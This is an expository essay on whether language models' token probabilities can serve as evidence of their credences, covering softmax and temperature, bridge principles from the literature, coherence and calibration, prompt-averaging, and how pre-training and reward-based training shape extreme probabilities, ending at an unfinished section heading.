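# Whether extreme or incoherent token probabilities can be evidence of a language model's credences

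## Token probabilities, credences and the two objections

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers one token at a time, using these probabilities to pick each one. Philosophers and statisticians also use probabilities to represent how confident someone is that a claim is true, and they call this degree of confidence a credence. Many researchers who test language models treat token probabilities as credences. If a model is asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75, they report that the model is 75% confident that he did.

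There are two common objections to treating token probabilities as evidence of a language model's credences. First, token probabilities are often extreme (very close to 0 or 1), even on questions that nobody can settle. Second, when researchers turn them into probabilities of claims, the results often break the laws of probability. The strength of each objection depends on where the numbers come from and on what a credence is.

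### How a model computes token probabilities

A model converts its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a long series of layers. At the end it has one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give it as

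$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the user can set. The exponential makes every score positive and keeps the order of the tokens. Dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 3, 1 and 0:

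| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 0.980 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| No | 1 | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| Perhaps | 0 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

Lowering the temperature magnifies the differences between the logits and makes the probabilities more extreme, while raising it makes them more even. The probabilities depend only on these differences, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them. With two tokens and a temperature of 1, a gap of about 6.9 between the logits is enough to give probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, but no finite gap gives exactly 1 and 0.

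Temperature makes it hard to read these numbers as credences, because the user chooses it, whereas a credence, if the model has one, should depend on the model. Keeling and Street suggest that the only non-arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1, because the model learned its probabilities at that setting. On that view, the relevant figure in the table is 0.844.

Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in passages from an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually includes fine-tuning on examples of instructions with good responses, and then reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each score is for a whole answer and is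 often based on human ratings.

A token probability means something slightly different after pre-training than after reward-based training. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe pre-training as estimating a distribution. An ideal pre-trained model would give each continuation its probability under the process that generated the text. Reward-based training instead scores individual answers. A model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the best-scoring answer, although developers normally add a penalty for straying too far from the pre-trained model. This training can therefore push token probabilities towards 0 or 1 for reasons that have little to do with the evidence for a claim.

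### Credence, coherence and calibration

Credences attach to propositions, which are what sentences claim to be the case. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" are different strings of tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the two sentences express the same state of affairs, so a method for measuring belief should return the same answer for both.

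A credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France is a very strong belief that Paris is in France. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from the belief that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France, which is a belief about a chance. Lennertz (2025), by contrast, sets out a view on which a credence of 0.5 that a package has arrived is the same thing as the belief that its arrival is 50% probable. Behaviourists treat credences as constructs derived from an agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that people who attribute credences to language models usually mean an internal state that helps explain what the model does, rather than either of these things. Such a state would play the same role as a person's confidence, which helps explain what she does.

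The probability axioms are short. No proposition has a probability below 0. A proposition that must be true has probability 1. And if A and B cannot both be true, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The rule for negation, P(A) + P(not-A) = 1, follows because A and not-A can't both be true and one of them must be. By the same reasoning, the probabilities of any list of exclusive alternatives that covers every possibility add up to 1.

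A set of credences is coherent if it obeys these axioms. The counterpart for yes-or-no beliefs is logical consistency. Probabilism is the view that credences *ought* to be coherent, which allows for credences that are not. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave the negation rule out of their definition of a model's credence, since someone can irrationally be confident of both a claim and its negation. Coherence comes in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein expect no system to be perfectly coherent, and they note that people are not.

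Calibration is different from coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if the claims to which she gives 70% turn out true about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Li, He and Li (2026) stress in *Beyond Calibration* that calibration on one form of question does not guarantee agreement between forms. Suppose a system is given ten claims, five of them true. When asked whether each claim is true, it answers 0.5 every time. When asked whether each claim is *false*, it answers 1 for the five false claims and 0 for the five true ones. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 0.5 for each true claim and 1.5 for each false one. A forecaster can also be coherent but badly calibrated, for example if she gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.1 every day in a desert.

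### Three ways to assign a confidence to a model

Researchers use three main techniques, which Keeling and Street illustrate with *Fight Club*.

One way to measure a language model's confidence in a proposition is to read off a token probability. The researcher enters "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and takes the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. Doing this in general requires a bridge principle, a rule for deriving a credence in a proposition from token probabilities. Whether any such rule works is disputed.

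Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If "David Fincher" comes back in 95 of 100 independent runs, the researcher infers a confidence of about 95% in that answer. If the runs split into 40 for Fincher, 25 for Quentin Tarantino and 35 for Sofia Coppola, she infers about 40% for Fincher. For single-token answers, these frequencies approach the token probabilities as the number of runs grows, if the software samples from the full distribution, which it often does not. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold p, so a low enough threshold makes almost any model look certain. Wagner and Abend note that sampling can often approximate a model's token probabilities, so counting is still useful when a company does not disclose them.

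The third technique is to ask "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and take the written reply, such as "75%", as the model's stated confidence. The model generates this reply token by token, so another run may produce a different figure. But the figure is separate from its token probability. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists a probability that appears as generated text as "a separate observable channel". If a model gave the token "75" a probability of 0.999, it would be almost certain to write "75%", but its stated confidence that Fincher directed the film would still be only 75%.

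### The two objections in one example

Herrmann and Levinstein mention the claim that there is an even number of stars in the Milky Way, about which no language model could reasonably have a firm belief. If we asked a model whether this is true, we might find that "Yes" has a token probability of 0.999. If we then asked, in a fresh conversation, whether the number of stars is *not* even, we might find that "Yes" has a probability of 0.9.

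The objection from extremity needs only the first answer. Nobody has counted the stars, so it would be odd for anything that responds to evidence to have a credence of 0.999, which amounts to odds of 999 to 1. According to the objection, the number must therefore be something other than a degree of belief. One alternative explanation is the form of the question. Wagner and Abend consider a coin that favours heads. Anyone who has to predict a single toss and wants to be right as often as possible should always answer "heads", so a model that predicts well in this sense gives "heads" a probability near 1 even though the coin's probability of landing heads is lower. *Certain but not Probable?*, by Toney and Wails, similarly distinguishes certainty about a token from agreement with the theoretical probabilities of the possible outcomes.

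The objection from incoherence needs both answers. Read as credences, 0.999 and 0.9 add up to 1.899, and the negation rule requires 1.

Yet neither answer breaks any law of probability by itself. Softmax makes the probabilities over next tokens sum to 1 after every prompt, whatever the model has learned. "Yes" can have 0.999 after the first question and 0.9 after the second, with all other tokens sharing the remaining 0.001 and 0.1. The axioms also do not relate these two probabilities to each other, because "the next token after this prompt is Yes" and "the next token after that prompt is Yes" are different events. The numbers conflict only if we read both as probabilities about the stars. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, uses "semantic coherence" for the constraint that would link such answers: the probability of "yes" after "is A true?" should equal the probability of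 "no" after "is A not true?". Softmax does not enforce this, so we need experiments to find out whether a model satisfies it.

Researchers have measured incoherent token probabilities, though the incoherence can be in the opposite direction from the star example. Li and colleagues took 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. For every label, they asked Qwen3.8-27B whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not, then compared the first-token probabilities of "yes". The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model favoured "no" both times. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the average difference fell to 0.122. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, applied several established techniques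 to claims with indeterminate truth values and also found that the models they tested did not give coherent answers.

### Two meanings of "evidence of a credence"

The implications of these findings depend on how token probabilities relate to credences. On one view, the token probability, after suitable processing, is the credence. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a proposition as the probability that the model assents to it, divided by the total probability that it assents or dissents. If they are right, this number can't differ from the model's actual confidence because the two are the same thing, although a rough calculation that counts only "yes" and "no" may miss the exact value.

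The other option is that the token probability is a fallible sign of a credence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, build this idea into a statistical model. They treat a belief as a hidden quantity between 0 and 1 that each output reflects noisily, ask a language model for 16 kinds of judgement or decision about the same case, and check whether one hidden number can account for all of them. They use the language model's outputs, including stated confidences, rather than token probabilities, but the same reasoning applies. A fallible sign can also be informative when its scale is wrong. A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer, and a token probability of 0.999 might indicate more confidence than one of 0.9 even if neither figure equals the model's credence.

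The force of the two objections depends on whether token probabilities are taken to be credences or only signs of them. If they are credences, an extreme token probability is an extreme credence, and incoherent token probabilities are incoherent credences. A critic then has to argue that nothing so extreme or so incoherent could be a credence. Those who treat token probabilities as signs can also reply that the probabilities may misrepresent the model's credences, but they then have to explain what token probabilities measure. Keeling and Street accept that repeated answers might in principle signal a model's credences, but object that nobody has described a mechanism that would make the signal reliable.

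### Three possible verdicts

Suppose some model does give the probabilities in the star example. It may have no credences, in which case its token probabilities reflect patterns in text and training, and nothing inside it is a degree of confidence about the stars. It may instead have irrational credences, and be almost sure both that the number of stars is even and that it is not. Or it may have a sensible credence of about 0.5 that the token probabilities measure badly, perhaps because the model tends to answer "Yes" to questions of this form.

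The conclusions are easy to confuse because incoherent numbers can support any of them. Inferring from incoherence that a model has no credences takes a further premise about how much coherence credences require. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses a premise of this kind from the philosophers Stoljar and Zhang, who hold that if language models think, they are rational, meaning that they make correct inferences in most cases. On that premise, a model cannot be a thinker that is mostly irrational. Hofweber and colleagues leave room for such a thinker by distinguishing the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because it is under no such standard. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares the choice to one that social scientists face when they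 study an unfamiliar culture and have to decide whether strange behaviour is irrational or has another explanation.

Further measurement can most directly support the conclusion that the original measurement was bad. If the wording of a question changes the token probability while the model's other answers and its decisions fit one stable degree of confidence, the token probability is probably a poor measure of that confidence. If the same contradiction appears however the question is worded, and the model also acts on it, irrational credences become more plausible. If no stable quantity helps to predict what the model does across different prompts, there is little reason to think it has credences. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and argue separately that even if models do have them, the usual techniques may fail to track them. The answer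 may also differ between models. Hofweber and colleagues think that a purely pre-trained model is generally arational, since its internal states serve only to fit the training text, but that fine-tuning for truthfulness can make the norms of coherence apply to a model.

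## From the probability of a word to the probability of a proposition

When asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but not to the proposition that Fincher directed the film. Deriving a probability for the proposition from the token probabilities requires a bridge principle. Keeling and Street examine three bridge principles, each meant to fix the previous one, and reject them all. Hofweber and colleagues defend a formula almost identical to the third.

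Suppose that a model's token probabilities after the question are as follows:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 |
| Other words of assent, such as "Sure" | 0.10 |
| No | 0.10 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| Everything else | 0.08 |

### "Yes", its synonyms and irrelevant tokens

The simple bridge principle equates a model's credence in a proposition X with the probability of "Yes" after a prompt, $s_X$, that asks the model to affirm or deny X:

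$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

In the example, the credence is 0.60. The rationale for the principle is that "Yes" should become more probable as the model becomes more confident. Keeling and Street object that "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the claim as well as "Yes" does. The principle would assign a lower credence to a model that varies its wording than to one that uses only "Yes" to agree, even if both were equally likely to agree.

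*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes the same problem in multiple-choice tests, where strings with the same meaning have to share a fixed amount of probability. Asked which nation in North America has the most people, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.", because people rarely write the name that way. The paper proposes dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. The method helps to rank answers, but it can't supply a credence, because the ratio can be greater than 1.

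The additive bridge principle deals with synonyms by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "Yes". If $C_{\text{Yes}}$ is the set of these tokens, then

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

which gives 0.70 in the example. There is some experimental support for adding up probabilities by meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled answers to open-ended questions and found that pre-trained models were remarkably well calibrated about the meanings of their answers, although their training had only been in predicting the next token. Calibration does not establish that the total is a credence, though. Keeling and Street cite a warning from other researchers that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

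Their own objection to the additive principle is that models also give some probability to tokens such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke", so the totals for "Yes" and "No" do not add up to 1. This is not in itself a contradiction, because the principle takes the model's credence that Fincher did *not* direct the film from a separate question and does not treat the probability of "No" after the original question as a credence in anything. The more serious problem is that irrelevant tokens lower the resulting credence. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.5, "No" had almost none and nonsense had the rest, the model would get the same credence as one that was evenly split between "Yes" and "No". Hofweber and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which the model declines to answer on the grounds that it is an AI language model. The probability of that reply doesn't measure how strongly the model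 believes the claim, but it still reduces the total for assent.

The normalised bridge principle divides the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

The example now gives 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. The calculation leaves out "triangle" because, unlike "Yes" and "No", it expresses no attitude to the claim.

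Keeling and Street think this reason defeats the principle. "Probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure" neither affirm nor deny that Fincher directed the film, but they express attitudes to the claim. They argue that if "Yes" counts because of what it means, "Probably" should count too.

It is hard to say how much "Probably" should count. Treating it as assent gives 0.82/0.92, or about 0.89, but this treats a hedge and a flat "Yes" as equally confident. We could instead let "Yes" stand for 1, "Probably" for 0.7 and "No" for 0, and take the average weighted by the token probabilities, which is 0.85. But the model's output gives us no basis for choosing 0.7, and the model may not use the word as we do. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, conclude that language models need better knowledge of what such expressions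 mean. It is also unclear whether "Yes" should stand for exactly 1. If it stood for 0.9 and "No" for 0.1, the average would fall to 0.79. Keeling and Street describe the underlying problem as having two scales, the probability of saying a word and the degree of confidence that the word expresses, and see no obvious way to combine them into one number.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues call their definition of credence the Minimal Assent Connection. If $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the replies that assent to p after the question "Is it the case that p?", and $ds(p)$ is the total for all the replies that dissent, the definition is

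$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Replies can be longer than one token. "I couldn't agree more" expresses assent, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Keeling and Street mention longer replies as a further difficulty, since there are infinitely many ways to affirm or deny a claim. Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no" for practical purposes, which gives 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86, in the example. They say experiments would have to establish how close this approximation is for a given model.

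A researcher could avoid most of these complications by telling the model to answer only "yes" or "no", or by blocking all other tokens. Hofweber and colleagues decide against this because it changes either the model or the text it has to continue, and they want a definition that applies to any language model as it stands.

They also leave out replies in which the model comments on its own confidence, such as "I am quite sure that p" or "It seems to me to be unlikely", because they want to be able to ask whether such comments are appropriate. A speaker should say that she is certain only if her credence is very high. If her credence depended partly on how often she said she was certain, we could not independently check whether her words matched her credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", in which only the first half is assent.

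They limit their definition to what they call revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers. If a model had learned to lie, in the sense of contradicting its own beliefs, the formula would give the wrong credence. They doubt that anyone can yet make sense of what a language model believes apart from what it says.

### Why one formula gets two verdicts

Keeling and Street treat a bridge principle as a claim about evidence for an internal state, so they want a reason to think that the ratio tracks that state. Hofweber and colleagues define credence, so they do not need a mechanism connecting the ratio to something else.

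But their definition does have empirical commitments. They also say that the stronger a belief is, the harder it is to give up when faced with new evidence or a conflict with weaker beliefs. The formula doesn't guarantee this. If claims with a ratio of 0.95 were easier to give up than claims with a ratio of 0.70, the ratio would not measure strength of belief in their sense.

They have a better reason for leaving out hedges than Keeling and Street's objection allows. They want to keep "Probably" separate so that they can check it against the credence, and are not claiming that it is as meaningless as "triangle". But their analysis of "I am quite sure that p" does not apply to "Probably", which contains no plain assent to separate from the hedge. This hardly matters when hedges are rare. In the example, the credence is 0.875 without "Probably" and 0.89 if it counts as assent. It matters a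 great deal when hedges are common. Suppose "Probably" has a probability of 0.97, "Yes" 0.029 and "No" 0.001. Leaving out the hedge gives a credence of 0.967, and counting it as assent gives 0.999. A person who answered "Probably" almost every time would seem much less confident than either figure suggests.

However, Keeling and Street set a very high standard. Each of their principles says that a model has a certain credence "just in case" the formula yields that number, so one counterexample refutes it. A formula can fail this test and still be a useful sign of confidence. Their scepticism about measurement is also compatible with models having credences. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), which they both later co-wrote, criticises some of the arguments for denying that language models have minds.

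Even if we could sort every reply perfectly into assent and dissent, the formulas would still assume that the probability of saying "Yes" equals the degree of belief, which does not seem to be true of people. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion Is Weak*, argue against the common view that a speaker needs knowledge or certainty before she may assert something. If they are right, someone with a credence of 0.7 that Fincher directed the film could properly answer "Yes" every time, so her probability of assent would be 1. Hofweber and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, more confidence goes with a higher probability of "yes". That would justify ranking a model's beliefs by the ratio, but it doesn't show that a ratio of 0.875 is a credence of 0.875.

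### How much probability the ratio rests on

Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.009 and "No" has 0.001. Normalising over these two answers gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, the same as if the original probabilities had been 0.9 and 0.1, even though 99% of the probability in the first case is on other tokens.

It matters which tokens that 99% is on. Under the normalised principle, we ignore it if the tokens are irrelevant. But a model that answers in full sentences might begin with "The" and go on to say either that the director was David Fincher or that it was somebody else. These answers are multi-token forms of assent and dissent, and they belong in the Minimal Assent Connection even though counting only "Yes" and "No" leaves them out.

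We can work out how wrong the count could be. Let a be the total probability of the replies we have classified as assent, and d the total for those we have classified as dissent. The correct ratio would be a if all the other replies were dissent and 1 − d if they were all assent, so it must lie between those two values. In the original example this range runs from 0.70 to 0.90. When "Yes" has 0.009 and "No" 0.001, it runs from 0.009 to 0.999, so we can infer almost nothing from the ratio of 0.9 until we know what the other replies are. Anyone who reports a normalised ratio should therefore also report a + d.

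The requirements are looser if we only want to know which answer a model favours. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that probability on other strings can't change the top answer if it is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the original example, assent leads dissent by 0.60 and everything else comes to 0.20, so we can tell which answer the model favours but not its exact credence. Some current methods need only this. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that asks several variants of a model whether two answers mean the same, and groups them only if every variant gives "yes" at least half of the probability that "yes" and "no" share at the first token. Values of 0.875 and 0.89 both meet that threshold.

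### Temperature and sampling

A user can change the supposed credence without changing the model by adjusting the temperature, T, which raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. In the example, the odds of "Yes" against "No" are 6 to 1 at a temperature of 1, so "Yes" has 0.86 of the two tokens' combined probability. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 36 to 1 and this share rises to 0.97. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 0.71.

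Sampling settings can distort the ratio even more. With top-k sampling and k = 2, the software would keep only "Yes" and "Probably" and set the probability of "No" to 0. The normalised ratio would then be exactly 1, which softmax can't produce. Counting answers can also give a frequency of 1 by chance. If a model says "Yes" 95% of the time, ten runs have a 60% chance of all giving "Yes".

Keeling and Street raise this problem mainly against counting repeated answers, but it applies equally to token probabilities read at an arbitrary temperature. They respond by combining the training temperature, usually 1, with top-p sampling at p = 1, which draws from the whole distribution.

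This answers the charge of arbitrariness well by identifying the probabilities that the model learned. But those are probabilities of tokens, and showing that they are also degrees of belief requires a further argument.

### Different wordings and their average

A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although both questions ask the same thing. Keeling and Street object that any principle tied to one prompt arbitrarily favours that prompt over equivalent ones. The Minimal Assent Connection has this problem too, because it fixes the wording as "Is it the case that p?". If another researcher used "Is p true?" in the definition instead, the two definitions might attribute different credences in p to the same model, and neither includes a reason to prefer one figure to the other.

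The obvious remedy is to average over several wordings. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this in a survey of 28 language models on 1,367 moral scenarios. Each scenario offered two actions, such as slowing down for a pedestrian or accelerating. They put the question in six forms, using three templates with the actions in either order, and sampled answers at a temperature of 1. They then sorted the answers by the action they favoured and averaged the results:

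$$p(a \mid Z(x)) = \sum_{z \in Z} p(a \mid z(x))\, p(z)$$

Here a is an action, x is the scenario, Z is the set of question forms and p(z) is the weight of form z. They gave every form the same weight, but they say that the analyst has to choose the weights and that different choices can lead to different conclusions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the same formula, also with equal weights.

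The weights can easily decide the result. Suppose a model gives an action a probability of 0.99 in one form and 0.01 in another, for an average of 0.5. If we add four more forms that closely resemble the first and also produce 0.99, the average rises to 0.83, though we have learned very little about the model.

Averaging can also obscure what kind of uncertainty a model shows. A model that gives 0.5 in both forms has the same average as one that gives 0.99 and 0.01. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also report how well the forms agree and how uncertain the model is within each form. In scenarios where one action was clearly better, some models looked uncertain because the wording changed their answers, while others were uncertain whatever the wording. Scherrer and colleagues find it hard to interpret a model that is confident in each form but inconsistent between them, because it seems to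 hold definite beliefs that depend on how the question is worded.

The result also depends on how we average. In the Milky Way example, "Yes" had a probability of 0.999 when the question was whether the number of stars is even and 0.9 when it was whether the number is not even. If we treat all the remaining probability as "No", the second answer implies a probability of only 0.1 that the number is even. The ordinary average of 0.999 and 0.1 is 0.55, which looks sensible for a question that nobody can answer. If we average the log odds and convert back to a probability, we get 0.91. The ordinary average is correct if a tendency to say "Yes" adds the same amount to the probability of "Yes" after both questions, while averaging the log odds is correct if it adds the same amount to the log odds of "Yes". We can't choose between the two methods without knowing how the tendency works. Choosing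 0.55 because it looks more reasonable would assume that the model's credence is reasonable, which is what we want to find out.

Keeling and Street accept that pooling answers to different wordings might deal with the problem, but they want an independent reason to think the pooled number would indicate a credence. One possible reason is that each answer reflects the same underlying confidence plus an error from the wording. If the errors are unrelated and not biased in one direction, averaging cancels them. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether the pooled number predicts how the model responds to new wordings and what it decides in related tasks.

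Smolin and Wilder have run a similar kind of test on models' written outputs. They checked how well a probability the model stated when asked once could replace the hidden belief they had inferred from many answers. For the best models, the single stated probability kept more than 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power. For weak models it did much worse, and their inferred beliefs were also less coherently related to their actions. The result is a reason to pool the outputs of weak models, but it also suggests that pooling helps least where the inferred belief is most useful. We can't tell from it whether averaged token probabilities would pass the same test.

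### Extremes and incoherences that come from the conversion

A bridge principle can make an ordinary set of token probabilities look incoherent. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities to its replies:

| | "Did Fincher direct it?" | "Did Fincher not direct it?" | Sum of the two credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assent | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Dissent | 0.20 | 0.60 | |
| Other replies | 0.20 | almost 0 | |
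| Additive credence | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Normalised credence | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 |

Only the additive credences obey the negation rule here. The opposite case is just as easy to construct. If assent and dissent both had probability 0.40 after each question, the additive credences would sum to 0.80 and the normalised ones to 1.

Hedges can produce larger discrepancies. Suppose exactly one of three people directed a film, and a model considers each equally likely to have done so. When asked about each person in turn, it nearly always says "Possibly", and it divides the remaining probability equally between "Yes" and "No". The normalised principle gives a credence of 0.5 for each person, for a total of 1.5 rather than 1, even though the model's hedged answers are reasonable.

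Temperature can create an incoherence that a test of negation would miss. If the ratio for each of the three people were 1/3 at a temperature of 1, the total would be 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 1 to 2 become 1 to 4, so each ratio falls to 0.2 and the total to 0.6. But if the ratios for a claim and its negation add up to 1 at one temperature, they do so at every temperature, because their odds remain reciprocals.

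The conversion can also conceal incoherence. If a researcher asks only whether Fincher directed the film and takes the normalised probability of "No" as the credence that he did not, the two credences add up to 1 by construction. Hofweber and colleagues avoid this by requiring a separate question for the negation.

But none of this explains the answers about the stars. Synonyms, hedges and irrelevant tokens together have at most 0.001 of the probability after one question and 0.1 after the other. However we classify those tokens, the two credences add up to at least 1.899 on all three of Keeling and Street's principles and on the Minimal Assent Connection. People may say "Yes" without being certain, but that doesn't explain the answers either, because a coherent speaker who said "Yes" only to claims she considered more likely than not could never say it to both questions.

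## Why training makes token probabilities extreme, and whether a credence can be extreme

None of the bridge principles explains why a model would give "Yes" a probability of 0.999 when nobody knows the answer. One reason is that pre-training and reward-based training favour different probabilities for the same event.

### Log loss and rewards for correct answers

Suppose that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model has to complete "The coin landed on". In pre-training, its penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the training text reports every toss accurately and the model gives "heads" a probability of q, its expected log loss is

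$$L(q) = -0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.7.

Now suppose that a developer asks the model to predict tosses, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers "heads" with probability q, its expected reward is

$$R(q) = 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This keeps rising until q reaches 1.

| Probability of "heads" | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
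|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.580 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.696 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.700 |

Log loss is a proper scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that the expected penalty under such a rule is lowest when the reported probability is the true one. The Brier score is also proper. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not). A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on a reported probability, so it can't encourage an accurate one.

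Log loss can still produce extreme probabilities. "Paris" almost always follows "The capital of France is", so a probability near 1 is a good estimate. Wagner and Abend point out that some text consists of predictions. If everyone who writes about the coin predicts heads before it is tossed, an ideal pre-trained model gives "heads" a probability of 1 in that context, although it has only learned how people write. As another example of misleading text, they cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow ones.

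Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pre-trained models' answers are often calibrated despite this. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could reduce its loss by making its favoured answer less probable whenever its confidence is 70%, and they argue that pre-training is likely to make such an easy improvement. The model can make this change only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They prove some steps of this argument and conjecture others. The argument doesn't apply to training that rewards correct answers, because making the favoured answer less probable would usually reduce the reward.

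### What a penalty for change does

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without a penalty for change, reward-based training pushes all of a model's probability onto the best-scoring output even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. The usual penalty for straying from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training, is a weight β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the reference model's probability for output x and $r(x)$ is the reward, the best probability is

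$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that the reference model gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 and that β is 0.1. The average reward is 0.7 for "heads" and 0.3 for "tails", so the best odds of "heads" against "tails" are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times e^{4} \approx 127$$

This is a probability of about 0.992. The model has learned nothing new about the coin, but its odds have risen from 7:3 to 127:1. With β = 1, the optimal probability would be 0.78, and with β = 0.05 it would be 0.9999.

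The penalty prevents a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A corollary in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the best model under the penalty does too. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that maximising expected reward pushes the model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this push. Some developers now leave the penalty out, as Damani and colleagues did in their experiments.

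When a question has several correct answers, a reward of 1 for each does not favor one correct answer over another, as Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. In his example, a reference model gives five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. As β approaches 0, the best distribution approaches one that excludes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A real model may be unable to represent this distribution, and Dymetman argues that lowering β then tends to concentrate its probability on a few correct answers. For small enough β, a distribution that is correct 98% of the time, with 0.88 on the third output alone, scores higher on the objective than one that is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions.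 The reference model gave the third output a lower probability than the second, so a probability of 0.88 here would not be a sign of greater confidence in that answer.

These calculations explain an extreme probability for a biased coin better than they explain 0.999 for the stars in the Milky Way. If "Yes" and "No" are equally likely to be correct, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever the model answers, and with a penalty for departing from the reference model, the best policy is to copy it. Something else would have to favour "Yes", such as human raters who like direct, affirmative answers. If the reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the average reward for "Yes" would have to exceed that for "No" by 0.69 to raise the probability to 0.999. With β = 0.01, a difference of 0.07 would be enough.

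### The case for written probabilities

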